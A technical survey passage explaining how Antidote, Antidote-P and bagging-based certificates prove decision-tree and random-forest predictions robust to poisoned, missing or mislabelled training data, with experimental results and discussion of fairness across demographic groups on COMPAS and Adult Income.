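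Because the sample has only 100 images, the share of all 2,163 test images that Antidote could prove robust at this budget could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 48%. The proven predictions may also include wrong ones, so certified accuracy on the sample is at most 38%, compared with the tree's ordinary accuracy of 97.6%.

Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that its prediction for one image of a seven is robust to 192 added records, about 1.5% of the training set. That proof covers about 10⁴³² training sets. Drews and colleagues picked this image as an illustration. For most digits, Antidote can prove robustness only to far fewer added records.

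The next table gives the results that Drews and colleagues report in detail for the two MNIST versions, along with the accuracy of each tree.

| Pixels and depth | Tree accuracy | Budget | Version of Antidote | Digits proved, of 100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued, depth 2 | 97.6% | 64 | either | 38 | about 800 s |
| Real-valued, depth 3 | 98.3% | 0.05% of records | disjunctive | 0 | all timed out |
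| Binary, depth 3 | 97.8% | 64 | disjunctive | 52 | 32 s |
| Binary, depth 3 | 97.8% | 64 | joined | 15 | 0.7 s |
| Binary, depth 4 | 98.3% | 128 | disjunctive | 0 | all timed out |
| Binary, depth 4 | 98.3% | 128 | joined | 1 | about 0.7 s |

At depth 3 on binary pixels, the disjunctive version used 1,650 MB of memory on average and the joined version used 150 MB. The disjunctive version's extra proofs are probably worth the extra memory to most users. But it loses this advantage at depth 4 with a budget of 128, where it never finishes within the hour and the joined version still proves one digit robust. Across all the experiments, 95% of the joined version's runs took less than 20 seconds and the longest took 232, although it attempted fewer of the hard cases. When it fails, it usually finishes but with intervals too wide to prove anything.

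### Depth, features and running time

The disjunctive version takes much longer on deeper trees. For binary MNIST and a budget of 64, its average time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. Going from depth 1 to depth 4 therefore multiplies the running time by about 3,000 and raises the tree's accuracy from 95.7% to 98.3%. On Mammographic Masses, accuracy peaks at depth 2.

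Deeper trees also make proofs harder to obtain. As Meyer and colleagues explain in their extension of Antidote, the poisoning budget stays the same while the groups shrink, and all the poisoned records might be in the group that the input reaches. If the first split divides the 13,007 images evenly, the input's group has about 6,500 images, and 64 of them, or 1%, may be poisoned. After another even split, the share is 2%. Part of the difficulty reflects a real weakness of deep trees, because an attacker needs fewer records to change the prediction of a small leaf. The rest comes from Antidote's bounds, which get looser with every step.

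Real-valued features are the other main obstacle. A binary pixel allows one test, so the binary version has 784 possible tests. A pixel with 256 brightness levels can have up to 255 threshold ranges, one for each gap between neighbouring values, which makes up to about 200,000 for the whole image. Many of these ranges divide the images in almost the same way, as thresholds of 120 and 121 do, so when Antidote keeps one, it tends to keep the others too. This makes the disjunctive version's list much longer. At depth 2 and a budget of 64, the average time was 0.5 seconds with binary pixels and about 800 seconds for the digits proved with real-valued ones. At depth 3 with real-valued pixels, the disjunctive version timed out on every digit, even at a budget of 0.05% (six or seven records).

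The finer pixels raise accuracy on these images only slightly, from 97.4% to 97.6% at depth 2. Meyer and colleagues used binary pixels in their MNIST experiments because these gave similar accuracy with much less time and memory. Coarser features are worth trying first for proofs of this kind.

The effect of the number of training records is harder to isolate. Drews and colleagues compare the datasets at depth 3 with a budget of about 0.5%, and report average times of 0.1 seconds for Iris, 0.2 for Mammographic Masses, 26 for Wisconsin breast cancer and 32 for binary MNIST. But a 0.5% budget is about 65 records for MNIST, two or three for the breast cancer data and less than one for Iris, where the smallest possible budget is already 0.8%. The breast cancer dataset has fewer records than Mammographic Masses and a smaller budget, yet it took over a hundred times as long. It has 30 real-valued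 features, while Mammographic Masses has five features, so the number of possible tests probably matters more than the number of records. Meyer and colleagues likewise found on other datasets that the number of distinct feature values had the most influence on time and memory.

These figures are from 2020. Antidote-P, the 2021 extension by Meyer and colleagues, reuses Antidote's code and its disjunctive version, and the 2023 article on Antidote in *Communications of the ACM* adds no new experiments. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reimplementation or a faster version for single trees. Antidote uses a single processor thread and handles each input separately, so a user can check many inputs in parallel. But the disjunctive version's time and memory grow exponentially with the budget, so a machine ten times as fast would raise the provable budget only a little.

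### What an unproved input means

At depth 2 on real-valued MNIST, with a poisoning budget of 64, Antidote could not prove that its predictions for 62 of the 100 digits were robust. Some of those predictions may be fragile, and others may be robust but unproved because Antidote's bounds were too loose or it reached its one-hour limit.

A depth-1 tree on Iris is really fragile. It has only two leaves for three species, so one leaf has to hold a mix of two. In this training set, those two species are equally common in that leaf, so removing a single flower decides which one the leaf predicts. No verifier could prove that leaf's predictions robust. A depth-2 tree can separate the two species, which makes the predictions more stable and raises accuracy to 90%.

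The tie also explains the odd accuracy of 20%. Iris has 50 flowers of each species, so two species with equal numbers in the training set also have equal numbers in the test set. Choosing either one would classify at least half of the test flowers correctly, so an accuracy of 20% suggests that the evaluation counted every tied prediction as an error.

On binary MNIST at depth 3, the disjunctive version proved 52 digits robust and the joined version proved 15, so at least 37 of the digits that the joined version left unproved are robust. Nobody knows how many of the 48 digits that the disjunctive version left unproved a more precise method could prove.

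Showing that a prediction is fragile requires finding a training set in Δₙ(T) that changes it. Meyer and colleagues searched for such sets at random on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with flipped labels as the threat. They took 100 test inputs, retrained a depth-1 tree on 10,000 randomly altered training sets, and checked whether the predictions changed. With up to 0.5% of the labels flipped, they found a counterexample for four inputs. Antidote-P can prove only 9.3% of the predictions robust at that level, which leaves about 87% undecided. With 3% flipped, they found counterexamples for 32 inputs, and 68% remained undecided.

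Random changes are a weak attack, so many of the undecided predictions may be fragile too. Researchers have since designed poisoning attacks for trees, as in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), and a targeted search of that kind could settle some of these cases.

### The verified learner and the library learner

Antidote's proofs apply to the simple greedy learner that Drews and colleagues described, and few people deploy exactly that program. A proof carries over to a library's tree only if the library's learner would give the input the same label as the verified learner when both are trained on any dataset in Δₙ(T), not just T.

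The tree learner in scikit-learn follows nearly the same rules as Antidote's when it uses a fixed depth, Gini impurity, complete numerical data, all features at every split and no pruning. One apparent difference is how it handles ties between splits. The library shuffles the features before each split and, according to its documentation, picks at random among equally good splits. Antidote's proofs cover every way of breaking such a tie. When labels tie, the library picks the class with the lowest index, so Antidote's final check is stricter than necessary.

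Rounding is a smaller gap. The library stores feature values as 32-bit numbers and calculates scores with limited precision, so it could choose a split slightly worse than the true best. A verifier could cover this by also keeping tests whose score intervals start just above B, the lowest upper end of any score interval. Using a random subset of features at each split is a bigger problem, because the subset may leave out the best test and the library may then choose one that Antidote has discarded.

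Some options, such as a minimum number of training records per leaf, would be easy to add to Antidote. The scikit-learn guide suggests starting with a minimum of five, although it says that one is often best when there are few classes. Antidote already checks whether a test leaves at least one record on each side in every possible dataset or only in some, so adding a minimum of five would only require changing the one in that check to five.

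Pruning is much harder. The library does not prune unless the user asks, but if asked, it grows the whole tree and then removes branches that improve the fit too little for their size. For a node t with a branch Tₜ below it, it calculates

α_eff = (R(t) − R(Tₜ)) / (|Tₜ| − 1),

where R(t) is the impurity of the node if it became a leaf, R(Tₜ) is the total impurity of the branch's leaves, weighted by their share of the training records, and |Tₜ| is the number of those leaves. It repeatedly removes the branch with the smallest value, until that value exceeds a limit set by the user.

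Pruning can change a prediction, as it does in the depth-2 tree for the 13 points. The tree's second split, x ≤ 0, lowers the total score from 3.11 to 1.75. Dividing the difference by 13 gives an α_eff of about 0.10. With a limit of 0.2, the library removes the split, and the prediction for an input of 0 changes from black to white. A proof for the unpruned tree would not apply to the pruned one.

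Antidote follows only the path of one input, but whether a node on that path survives pruning depends on all the leaves below it, including those the input never reaches. A verifier for pruned trees would therefore have to bound the impurity and the number of leaves for whole branches across all possible datasets, and would lose much of the advantage of following a single path.

### Steps that come before the tree

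Preparing the data can break the guarantee even if the tree learner matches Antidote's exactly. Antidote assumes that removing a record leaves the others unchanged, which is false if a program first calculates something from the full training set and uses it to alter every record.

Imputation, which fills in missing values, is an example. Suppose the program replaces each missing income with the average income in the training set. Removing one very rich person lowers the average, and so lowers every filled-in income. The resulting dataset is not a subset of the original, so no pair ⟨T, n⟩ describes it properly. A verifier could store each filled-in income as a range, but some tests on those records would then return "maybe", and the counts on each side of a split would become less certain. Filling the gaps with a constant chosen in advance avoids the problem, and the existing proof applies.

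scikit-learn can also handle missing values inside the tree. For each threshold it tries sending all the records with a missing value left and then right, and keeps the better option. Antidote could treat these as two separate tests, which would roughly double the number of candidates. There is one complication. If a feature has no missing values in training, the library sends a later input that lacks the feature to the side with more training records. If only a few training records have missing values, an attacker may have added all of them, so the verifier would have to allow for both rules.

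Binning sorts exact values into a small number of groups, usually to speed up training. Boundaries fixed in advance do not affect the proof. For example, the cut-off of 128 used for the binary MNIST images does not depend on the training data. Many programs instead choose boundaries that put equal numbers of training records in each bin. Removing records then moves the boundaries, and other records may change bins. But n removals can move a boundary past at most about n records in sorted order, so a verifier could represent the boundary as a range between two known values, much as Antidote already does for thresholds.

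Finally, Antidote takes the tree's depth as given, but in practice people often train trees of several depths and keep the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, an attacker may have poisoned it too, and a few bad records could make depth 3 score higher than depth 2. The proof would then cover a depth-3 tree that the user would not have chosen with clean data.

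Antidote could cover the choice of depth without new theory. If it proves the same label for an input at every depth under consideration, choosing between those depths cannot affect the prediction. For binary MNIST with a budget of 64 and depths 1 to 4, the average times add up to about 16 minutes per digit, nearly all of it for depth 4. However, an input that fails at any one depth remains unproved. Fixing the depth before looking at the data, or choosing it with a separate dataset that the attacker could not have touched, takes less computation.

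## Antidote-P: missing records, wrong labels and fake records

Antidote's proofs only cover the possibility that someone added records that do not belong in the training data. The data may also be flawed because a bank turned down applicants who deserved a loan, a survey skipped a poor neighbourhood, or an attacker changed labels. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Meyer and colleagues presented Antidote-P, which extends Antidote to such cases. The P refers to programmable error models, which let the user describe the suspected errors. Given this description, the training set and an input, Antidote-P tries to prove that correcting the errors, wherever they are, could not change the label predicted for the input.

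### Describing the errors

A description consists of one or more basic error models, each with its own budget: FAKEₙ for fake records (Antidote's original threat), MISSₙ for missing records and FLIPₙ for wrong labels.

The user can restrict any of the three to a subgroup by adding a condition g that the affected records must meet. For missing records this gives

MISSₙᵍ(T) = {T′ ⊇ T : |T′ ∖ T| ≤ n, and g is true of every record in T′ ∖ T}.

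The condition may refer to the label as well as the features. If an employer suspects that managers marked down some of the women on their staff, g can select women with a negative evaluation, and FLIPₙᵍ then allows up to n of those evaluations to be wrong. The restriction makes the perturbed set smaller, so Antidote-P can prove more predictions robust. However, the proof rests on a stronger assumption, since it requires all the men's evaluations to be correct.

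Models can also be combined, for example to allow for up to 1% of women's evaluations being wrong and up to 2% of Black men's records being missing. The order of the changes then matters. Suppose one model adds a woman's record with a positive label and another flips one woman's label. The new record can end up with a negative label only if it is added before the flip.

Antidote-P always adds missing records first, then flips labels, then removes fakes. Meyer and colleagues prove that this order produces every dataset that any other order could. They list the ways a single record can change, either once or twice (such as a flip followed by a removal), and show that the fixed order allows all the useful combinations.

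If a description contains two models of the same type, Antidote-P merges them by adding the budgets and accepting records that meet either condition. For example, up to five wrong labels among women and up to ten among men become up to 15 wrong labels among women or men. The method stays sound because the merged model covers every case the user described, but it must also prove robustness in cases the user had ruled out, such as 15 wrong labels among women alone.

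Combining MISSₙ with FAKEₙ handles attackers who alter features. Changing a record is equivalent to removing it and adding another, so the combination covers any changes to up to n records.

### A finite calculation for infinitely many datasets

For any one test, a missing record matters only through its label and the side it falls on. This is true even though allowing for just one missing record can mean infinitely many possible datasets, which makes missing records look like the hardest of the three errors to handle.

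Take a group T in which c records carry label i. Suppose that the missing records include a with label i and b with other labels. In the completed group, the share of label i is

(c + a) / (|T| + a + b).

Raising a never lowers this share, and raising b never increases it. With at most n missing records, the share is therefore lowest when all n carry other labels and highest when all n carry label i. Under MISSₙ it always lies in

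[c / (|T| + n), (c + n) / (|T| + n)].

The features of the missing records do not appear in the formula, which is how two divisions can cover an infinite set. Flipping labels leaves the size of the group unchanged, so under FLIPₙ the share lies in

[(c − min(n, c)) / |T|, (c + min(n, |T| − c)) / |T|].

The minimums are there because nobody can flip more labels of one kind than the group contains.

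The paper's running example has nine job applicants, with test scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The employer accepted the four who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9, and rejected the other five. If one record is missing, the accepted share is in [4/10, 5/10]. If one label is wrong, it is in [3/9, 5/9]. Meyer and colleagues instead print [4/10, 6/10] and [4/9, 6/9]. The first interval is too wide for either class, and the second is correct for the share of *rejected* applicants.

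These share intervals are exact for a single unrestricted error model, because some dataset in the perturbed set reaches each end. They are slightly less precise when error models are combined. One example in the paper has seven records, two of them in class 0. Up to two records may be missing and up to two labels may be wrong, but only one class-0 record is eligible for a flip. The lowest possible share of class 0 is 1/9, which results from adding two class-1 records and flipping the eligible class-0 record. The formula that Meyer and colleagues prove sound gives 0, because it counts the two added records both as class 1 and as class-0 records available for flipping.

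The remaining steps follow Antidote's disjunctive version, except that the size of a group lies in the interval [|T|, |T| + n] under MISSₙ and is a single number under FLIPₙ.

The soundness theorem assumes a fixed list of permitted tests. This matters more for missing records than for fakes. If the learner computes its thresholds from the data, as scikit-learn's does, a missing applicant with a score of 20 would create a new test between 9 and 20, separating that applicant from the nine known ones. A list based on the nine known scores doesn't contain this test. The proof applies to such a learner only if the list covers every test that a missing record could create.

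### One hiring decision

Meyer and colleagues use the nine applicants to illustrate a proof from start to finish. They call the quality of a split its *cost*, which Drews and colleagues call its score. With a depth limit of 1, the learner chooses the split score ≤ 3, which has a cost of 1.6. The left side has four rejected applicants, and the right side has four accepted and one rejected. A new Black applicant with a score of 7 goes right, so the tree predicts acceptance.

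Now suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. Two of the rejected applicants are Black, with scores of 1 and 8. The error model is FLIP₁ᵍ, with g true of rejected Black applicants, and it describes three datasets: the original, one that corrects the label of the applicant who scored 1, and one that corrects the label of the applicant who scored 8. Without the restriction to rejected Black applicants, the model would describe ten datasets.

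Only rejections can be wrong under this model, so the accepted share on the right side can rise but not fall. It lies in [0.8, 1], and the rejected share lies in [0, 0.2]. These intervals do not overlap, so as long as the learner splits at 3, it accepts the new applicant whichever of the three datasets is correct.

The learner splits at 3 on all three datasets, at costs of 1.6, 3.1 and 0, so the prediction is robust. Under the paper's formulas, however, Antidote-P keeps all eight splits as candidates, because the cost interval for score ≤ 3 runs from 0 to 4 and the other seven intervals all start at 3 or lower. The proof then fails, because score ≤ 7 sends the new applicant left, to four rejected applicants and three accepted ones, and correcting the label at 1 reverses that majority. The paper instead reports that Antidote-P finds score ≤ 3 to be the only possible split.

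Interval arithmetic treats linked quantities as independent, which is also why Antidote failed on the 13 points. With the true range of costs for each split, only the splits at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 would remain. In all three datasets, each of these five splits sends the new applicant to a group where most applicants were successful, so the proof would succeed.

### What Antidote-P proved

Meyer and colleagues ran their main experiments on three datasets common in fairness research. Adult Income is used to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold, COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and Drug Consumption to predict whether a person uses drugs. For each dataset, they chose the smallest tree depth at which adding another level would raise accuracy by no more than 1%.

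| Dataset | Training records | Depth | Accuracy | Distinct feature values | Normalised cost of best first split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 83% | 22,100 | 0.30 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 76% | 219 | 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 64% | 53 | 0.45 |

The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P proved robust. The budget is a percentage of the training set, and a dash means the run needed more than 96 GB of memory.

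| Error model | Dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISS | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| MISS | COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| MISS | Adult Income | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| FLIP | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| FLIP | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
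| FLIP | Adult Income | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| FLIP, only Black people with positive labels | COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| FLIP, only women with negative labels | Adult Income | 98.6 | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.8 |

With 0.2% of the labels possibly wrong, Antidote-P proved 94.5% of predictions robust on Drug Consumption, 70.2% on Adult Income and 47.8% on COMPAS. That 0.2% is about 65 labels for Adult Income, but nine for COMPAS and only two or three for Drug Consumption. At 0.05%, the Drug Consumption budget is less than one record, so the first figure in its rows means little.

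Antidote-P certifies many more predictions when the errors are restricted to a subgroup. On COMPAS with a 1% budget, the certification rate is 24.2% if only Black people's positive labels can be wrong, compared with 3% if any label can be. On Adult Income, the restricted runs also finished at budgets where the unrestricted ones ran out of memory.

Adult Income needs a lot of memory because it has many distinct feature values. With 0.1% of its labels in doubt, verifying one prediction took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB. With 0.6% in doubt, it took about 5,200 seconds and 60 GB. The other datasets usually took less than a tenth of a second per input.

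Meyer and colleagues also tested Antidote-P on the binary images of ones and sevens, with trees of depth 2. It proved 68% of the predictions robust with 1% of the records missing, and 38% with 1% of the labels wrong. Because binary pixels allow only finitely many images, the possible training sets can be counted, and each proof for 1% missing records covered more than 10³⁰⁴⁶⁰ of them.

### Why wrong labels do more damage than missing records

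A flip moves a record from one class to another, so it changes the difference between the two counts by two, while an added record changes it by one. A leaf with 60 records of one class and 40 of the other reaches a tie after 10 flips or 20 additions. Away from the limits, the share interval is also wider for FLIP, at 2n/|T|, than for MISS, at n/(|T| + n).

The results roughly agree. On all three datasets, the rate for label flips at 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% is at most the rate for the same budget of missing records and at least the rate for twice that budget.

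Removing a record and adding it back with another label has the same effect as flipping its label, so a model that allows removals and additions can imitate any flip. It also allows many other changes, since the added record can have any features. On COMPAS, Antidote-P proved 71.5% of predictions robust to 0.1% flips, but only 52.9% when 0.1% of the records might be fake and another 0.1% missing. (The paper's text gives 50.5% for this case, but its table lists that figure for missing records combined with flips.) FLIP is therefore the better choice for someone who doubts only the labels, because Antidote-P can prove fewer predictions robust under the more general model, with no benefit in return.

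### Why poorly separated data are harder

Wrong labels can change a tree's prediction by changing the majority in a leaf or by changing which split the learner chooses. In the hiring example, correcting the label at 8 changes only the shares on the right side, while flipping the label at 2 moves the best split from 3 to 1. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) makes the same distinction for random label noise, separating "leaf regret" under a fixed tree from "structural regret" when the tree itself varies. Its guarantees are statistical, whereas Antidote-P has to allow for the worst case of both effects at once.

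Poor separation makes both kinds of change easier. With two classes, a group with an impurity of 0.30 has a majority of about 82%, while one with an impurity of 0.45 has a majority of about 66%. When even the best split is poor, other splits are likely to have similar scores, so a few labels can determine which split is chosen.

On COMPAS, the choice of split is probably the larger problem. A budget of 1% allows 46 wrong labels, which can reduce the difference between two class counts by 92. A leaf of 2,000 records with a 66% majority has a difference of 640, so it would easily keep its majority, yet Antidote-P proved only 3% of the COMPAS predictions robust at that budget. The choice of split also seems to explain the sudden fall on Drug Consumption, from 85.1% of predictions proved robust at a budget of 0.7% to 7.1% at 1%. Those budgets differ by about four labels, which probably added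 a candidate split that sends most people to a group with a different or uncertain majority.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to separation, and the fact that even the best COMPAS split separates the classes poorly supports this. But Adult Income has the best separation of the three and a lower rate than Drug Consumption, partly because its tree has two levels. When Meyer and colleagues gave all three trees a depth of 2, the rates for 0.2% flips followed the order of separation, with 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS. For 0.1% flips, however, Drug Consumption still had a higher rate than Adult Income (83.8% versus 72.9%), so separation and depth do not fully explain the differences.

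Adding a third level to the tree lowers the rate sharply. On Drug Consumption with 0.1% label flips (about one label), it falls from 94.5% at depth 1 to 8.5% at depth 3.

### Whose predictions are provable

An overall robustness rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. On COMPAS with 0.4% label flips, Antidote-P proved robustness for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and 0% of Black people. The same split is best for every combination of race and gender, but it separates the classes better in some groups than in others, with a normalised cost of 0.41 for White women and 0.46 for Black people.

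On Adult Income the differences are much smaller. The rate for Black men is about five percentage points lower than for other groups, and at larger budgets the rate for White women is also about five points lower than for White men and Black women. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) also found, in experiments with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, that random noise in the training labels affected some people's predictions much more than others'.

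The gap in robustness between Black and White people on COMPAS depends heavily on the error model. Meyer and colleagues tried two restricted versions of FLIP. In one, only Black people's positive labels can be wrong, to represent their excessive policing and conviction. Antidote-P proved robustness for about 50% of every group with 0.4% flips, but for 32.9% of White people and no Black people from 1.1% up to at least 10.8%. In the other version, only White people's negative labels can be wrong, to represent offences by White people that the police missed. The gap then almost disappears, and Black men, whose rate was among the lowest under unrestricted flips, have the highest rate of any group.

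Both versions describe the same inequality but lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whose predictions are reliable. One likely reason is that errors confined to White people's labels cannot change the count of Black reoffenders in any group, so they have little effect on a leaf that consists mostly of Black people. In work on linear models, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, argue that any choice of error model is a normative judgement and recommend making it with experts on the subject. An analyst who reports a gap between groups should at least report it under more than one plausible error model.

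A low rate for a group could mean that its predictions are fragile or that Antidote-P's bounds are too loose for that group. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the gap under unrestricted flips comes from the data, citing their random search for harmful label changes among 100 test inputs. With 3% of the labels flipped, the search found flips that changed the prediction for half of the Black women in the sample, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men.

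This supports their view of the direction of the gap but doesn't explain its size. The groups within a sample of 100 are small, and 3% is more than seven times the 0.4% budget at which the rates were 50.4% and 0%. At 0.5%, the search found harmful changes for only four of the 100 people, so nearly all the Black defendants without a proof at 0.4% could still have robust predictions. A rate of exactly 0% also suggests that one or two surviving splits, perhaps including a split on race itself, block every proof for Black defendants. If tighter bounds eliminated those splits, the rate could rise sharply. For the restricted model with Black people's positive labels, Meyer and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data or the abstraction causes the gap.

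### Wrong assumptions and wrong predictions

The proof applies only if the perturbed set contains the true training set. The true set may lie outside it if the user allows for 20 wrong labels when there are 30, or assumes that only women's evaluations are wrong when some of the men's are too. Antidote-P cannot detect such mistakes, because it works only from the flawed data and the user's description of the flaws.

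The three basic models also cannot describe every kind of error efficiently. Suppose a faulty scale added as much as five grams to every weight in the training set. The user could describe this as replacing all the records, but with a budget that large, no prediction could be certified. A useful certificate would need a fourth model, in which many feature values each change by a small amount.

A robust prediction may also be wrong. On Drug Consumption, Antidote-P proved 94.5% of predictions robust to 0.2% flips, but the tree is right only 76% of the time. If both figures come from the same test inputs, at least 18.5% of all predictions are provably robust and wrong. On COMPAS, Antidote-P proved 89% of predictions robust to 0.05% missing records, and the tree's accuracy is 64%, so under the same assumption the minimum is 25%. The rates in the table include robust predictions that are wrong,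 so they can be far higher than certified accuracies. Meyer and colleagues add that a proof cannot show whether a machine should make a prediction at all, and that they do not endorse software that predicts reoffending by using COMPAS as a test.

A certificate also doesn't show that the model treats similar people alike. Antidote-P compares the labels that one person would get from many training sets, whereas individual fairness, a standard notion in research on fair algorithms, compares the labels that two similar people get from one model. A tree could split on gender, accepting every man and rejecting every woman, and all of these decisions could be provably robust. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) combines the two requirements for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training records.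 Its certificate requires that a person get the same label as anyone who differs only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, and slightly in other features, even if up to n training labels are wrong.

When Antidote-P cannot find a proof, someone still has to decide what to do about the person concerned. Meyer's dissertation, *Robustness to Multiplicity in the Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), which includes the work on trees, treats a failed proof as a reason not to rely blindly on the model. It also reports a study of how non-experts think such cases should be resolved. They had strong opinions, which often conflicted with researchers' recommendations.

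## Random forests: how far random sampling protects

Antidote and Antidote-P cannot verify the trees of a typical random forest, because the forest's learner considers only a random subset of the features at each split. However, each tree trains on its own random sample of the records, so a bad record can influence only the trees whose samples contain it. If those trees are few enough, they cannot change the outcome of the vote.

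*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) turned this idea into a certificate for bagging, which trains many models on random samples and combines their predictions by vote. The proof doesn't depend on how the models learn, so it still applies when trees choose features at random.

### Counting the trees an attacker can reach

Jia and colleagues write n for the number of training records (not for the budget, as in the work on Antidote), k for the number of records each tree draws, and r for the budget. Suppose first that the attacker alters r records in any way. Trees draw with replacement, so a single draw misses all the altered records with probability 1 − r/n, and all k draws miss them with probability

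(1 − r/n)ᵏ.

A tree that misses them trains on the same records as it would have without the attack, so it votes the same way. For every other tree, the proof assumes the worst, which is that a single altered record lets the attacker dictate the vote. Let q = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ be the chance that a tree draws an altered record, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of trees that vote for the winning label and the runner-up. The most harmful attack moves a share q of the votes from the winner to the runner-up. This lowers p₁ by q and raises p₂ by q, so the prediction is certain to survive if

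p₁ − p₂ > 2q.

If all the trees agree, the gap is 1 and q has to be below one half.

A standard random forest draws as many records for each tree as the training set contains, so k = n. The chance that a tree's sample omits a given record is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for any large n. One altered record is therefore in the samples of about 63% of the trees. Because this is more than half, the argument cannot certify any prediction, even a unanimous one.

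If each tree draws n/100 of the n records, the chance that it misses all r altered records is about e^(−r/100). This chance stays above one half as long as r is below 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3, so a unanimous vote tolerates 69 altered records. If each tree draws k records, a unanimous vote tolerates up to about 0.69 · n/k altered records. To certify against even one, each tree must therefore draw fewer than about 0.69n records.

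The same inequality applies to forests that average the trees' class proportions, as scikit-learn's do, because a corrupted tree can at most move its whole contribution from one label to another.

### Why removals are easier to certify

Jia and colleagues also allow the attacker to insert and delete records, which changes the size of the training set. If n′ is the new size, a budget of r allows any n′ from n − r to n + r. They certify the prediction if, for every n′ in that range,

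(n′/n)ᵏ − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)ᵏ + 1 < p₁ − p₂.

(The full theorem subtracts two rounding terms from the gap, each smaller than 1/nᵏ.) With n′ = n, this is the same condition as before. If the attacker can only delete records, then n′ = n − r and the condition becomes

p₁ − p₂ > q,

which requires half as large a gap. If the attacker can only insert records, the gap has to exceed (1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1.

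Deletions do less harm because they create no new samples. Any sample a tree could draw from the smaller dataset could also be drawn from the larger one, and a tree trained on that sample votes the same way in either case.

This matters for fake records, where the defender needs a proof about removals. Suppose k = n, with 99% of trees voting white and 1% voting black. Removing one record rules out about 63% of the possible samples. In the worst case, all the black votes come from the remaining 37%, where they make up 2.7%. After three removals, about 5% of the samples remain, and black has at most 20% of their votes. After four, less than 2% remain, and black could have a majority. So a standard forest with this vote is provably robust to three fake records, but the same method cannot certify it against a single altered one. An altered record is more dangerous because the attacker chooses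 what replaces the original.

Standard forests are also stable against the loss of a typical record. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves that, for any dataset, dropping one training record at random usually changes the output of a bagged model very little. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends this to several records, and *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) covers samples of any size. But an attacker doesn't choose records at random, so these average-case results don't rule out a successful attack.

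Jia and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible without assumptions about the base learner. For any larger budget, some learner would produce the same vote shares on the original data but lose the majority, or tie, after an attack. That learner may be nothing like a decision tree. A real tree often keeps its vote when one of its records changes, so real forests are probably more robust than the certificate shows. Proving this would require analysing the trees themselves, a difficult step that bagging avoids.

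### From an ideal vote to a real forest

The shares p₁ and p₂ refer to a vote over all nᵏ possible samples, which are too many to train a model on each. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models on random samples and use the models' votes to calculate a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. If the first bound is not above the second, the method abstains. They set the error rate so that the certificates for the whole test set are all correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.

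Using fewer trees makes the bounds wider. With 10,000 training records, 100 draws per tree, two labels and a unanimous vote, the certified budget is 69 if the vote shares are known exactly. At 99.9% confidence for a single input, it falls to 67 with 1,000 trees and 55 with 100 trees. Certifying 10,000 test inputs at once with 1,000 trees lowers it from 67 to 65, because the allowed error must be divided among the inputs.

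The certificate applies to the ideal vote, and a particular forest is likely to agree with that vote only if its random draws are independent of the attack. An attacker who knows the draws can do much more damage by altering the records that appear in the most trees. If 100 trees each draw 100 records from a set of 10,000, the average record is in one tree, but a few are in about six. Altering roughly ten of the most frequently drawn records would therefore affect the training data of more than half the trees. A defender who relies on the ideal certificate should keep the random seed secret or draw the samples after collecting the data.

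In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead certify the samples the learner actually drew. They fix the random seeds so that sampling and training are reproducible, and track which models each training record reaches. An integer program then finds the largest number of test predictions that an attacker could change with one set of altered records. Pointwise certificates are more pessimistic because they allow the attacker to pick a different set for each test input. No predictions can be certified once the altered records can reach more than half of the models.

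Chen and colleagues tested two tabular datasets with 40 models, each trained on 5% of the data, using naive Bayes classifiers for Bank and support vector machines for Electricity. With a budget of four, which allows two altered records because each counts as a deletion and an insertion, they certified 88% of the Electricity predictions and 22% of the Bank predictions. With a budget of six, they certified none, because random sampling puts some records in many more models than others. When they used a hash function to limit how many models each record could reach, they certified 98% and 66% of the predictions with the same budget.

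### The cost of small samples

A smaller k makes each tree less likely to draw a bad record but gives it less to learn from. COMPAS has 4,629 training records, so k = n/100 would leave 46 per tree. Jia and colleagues found that a larger k raises accuracy on clean data but makes certified accuracy fall faster as the budget grows.

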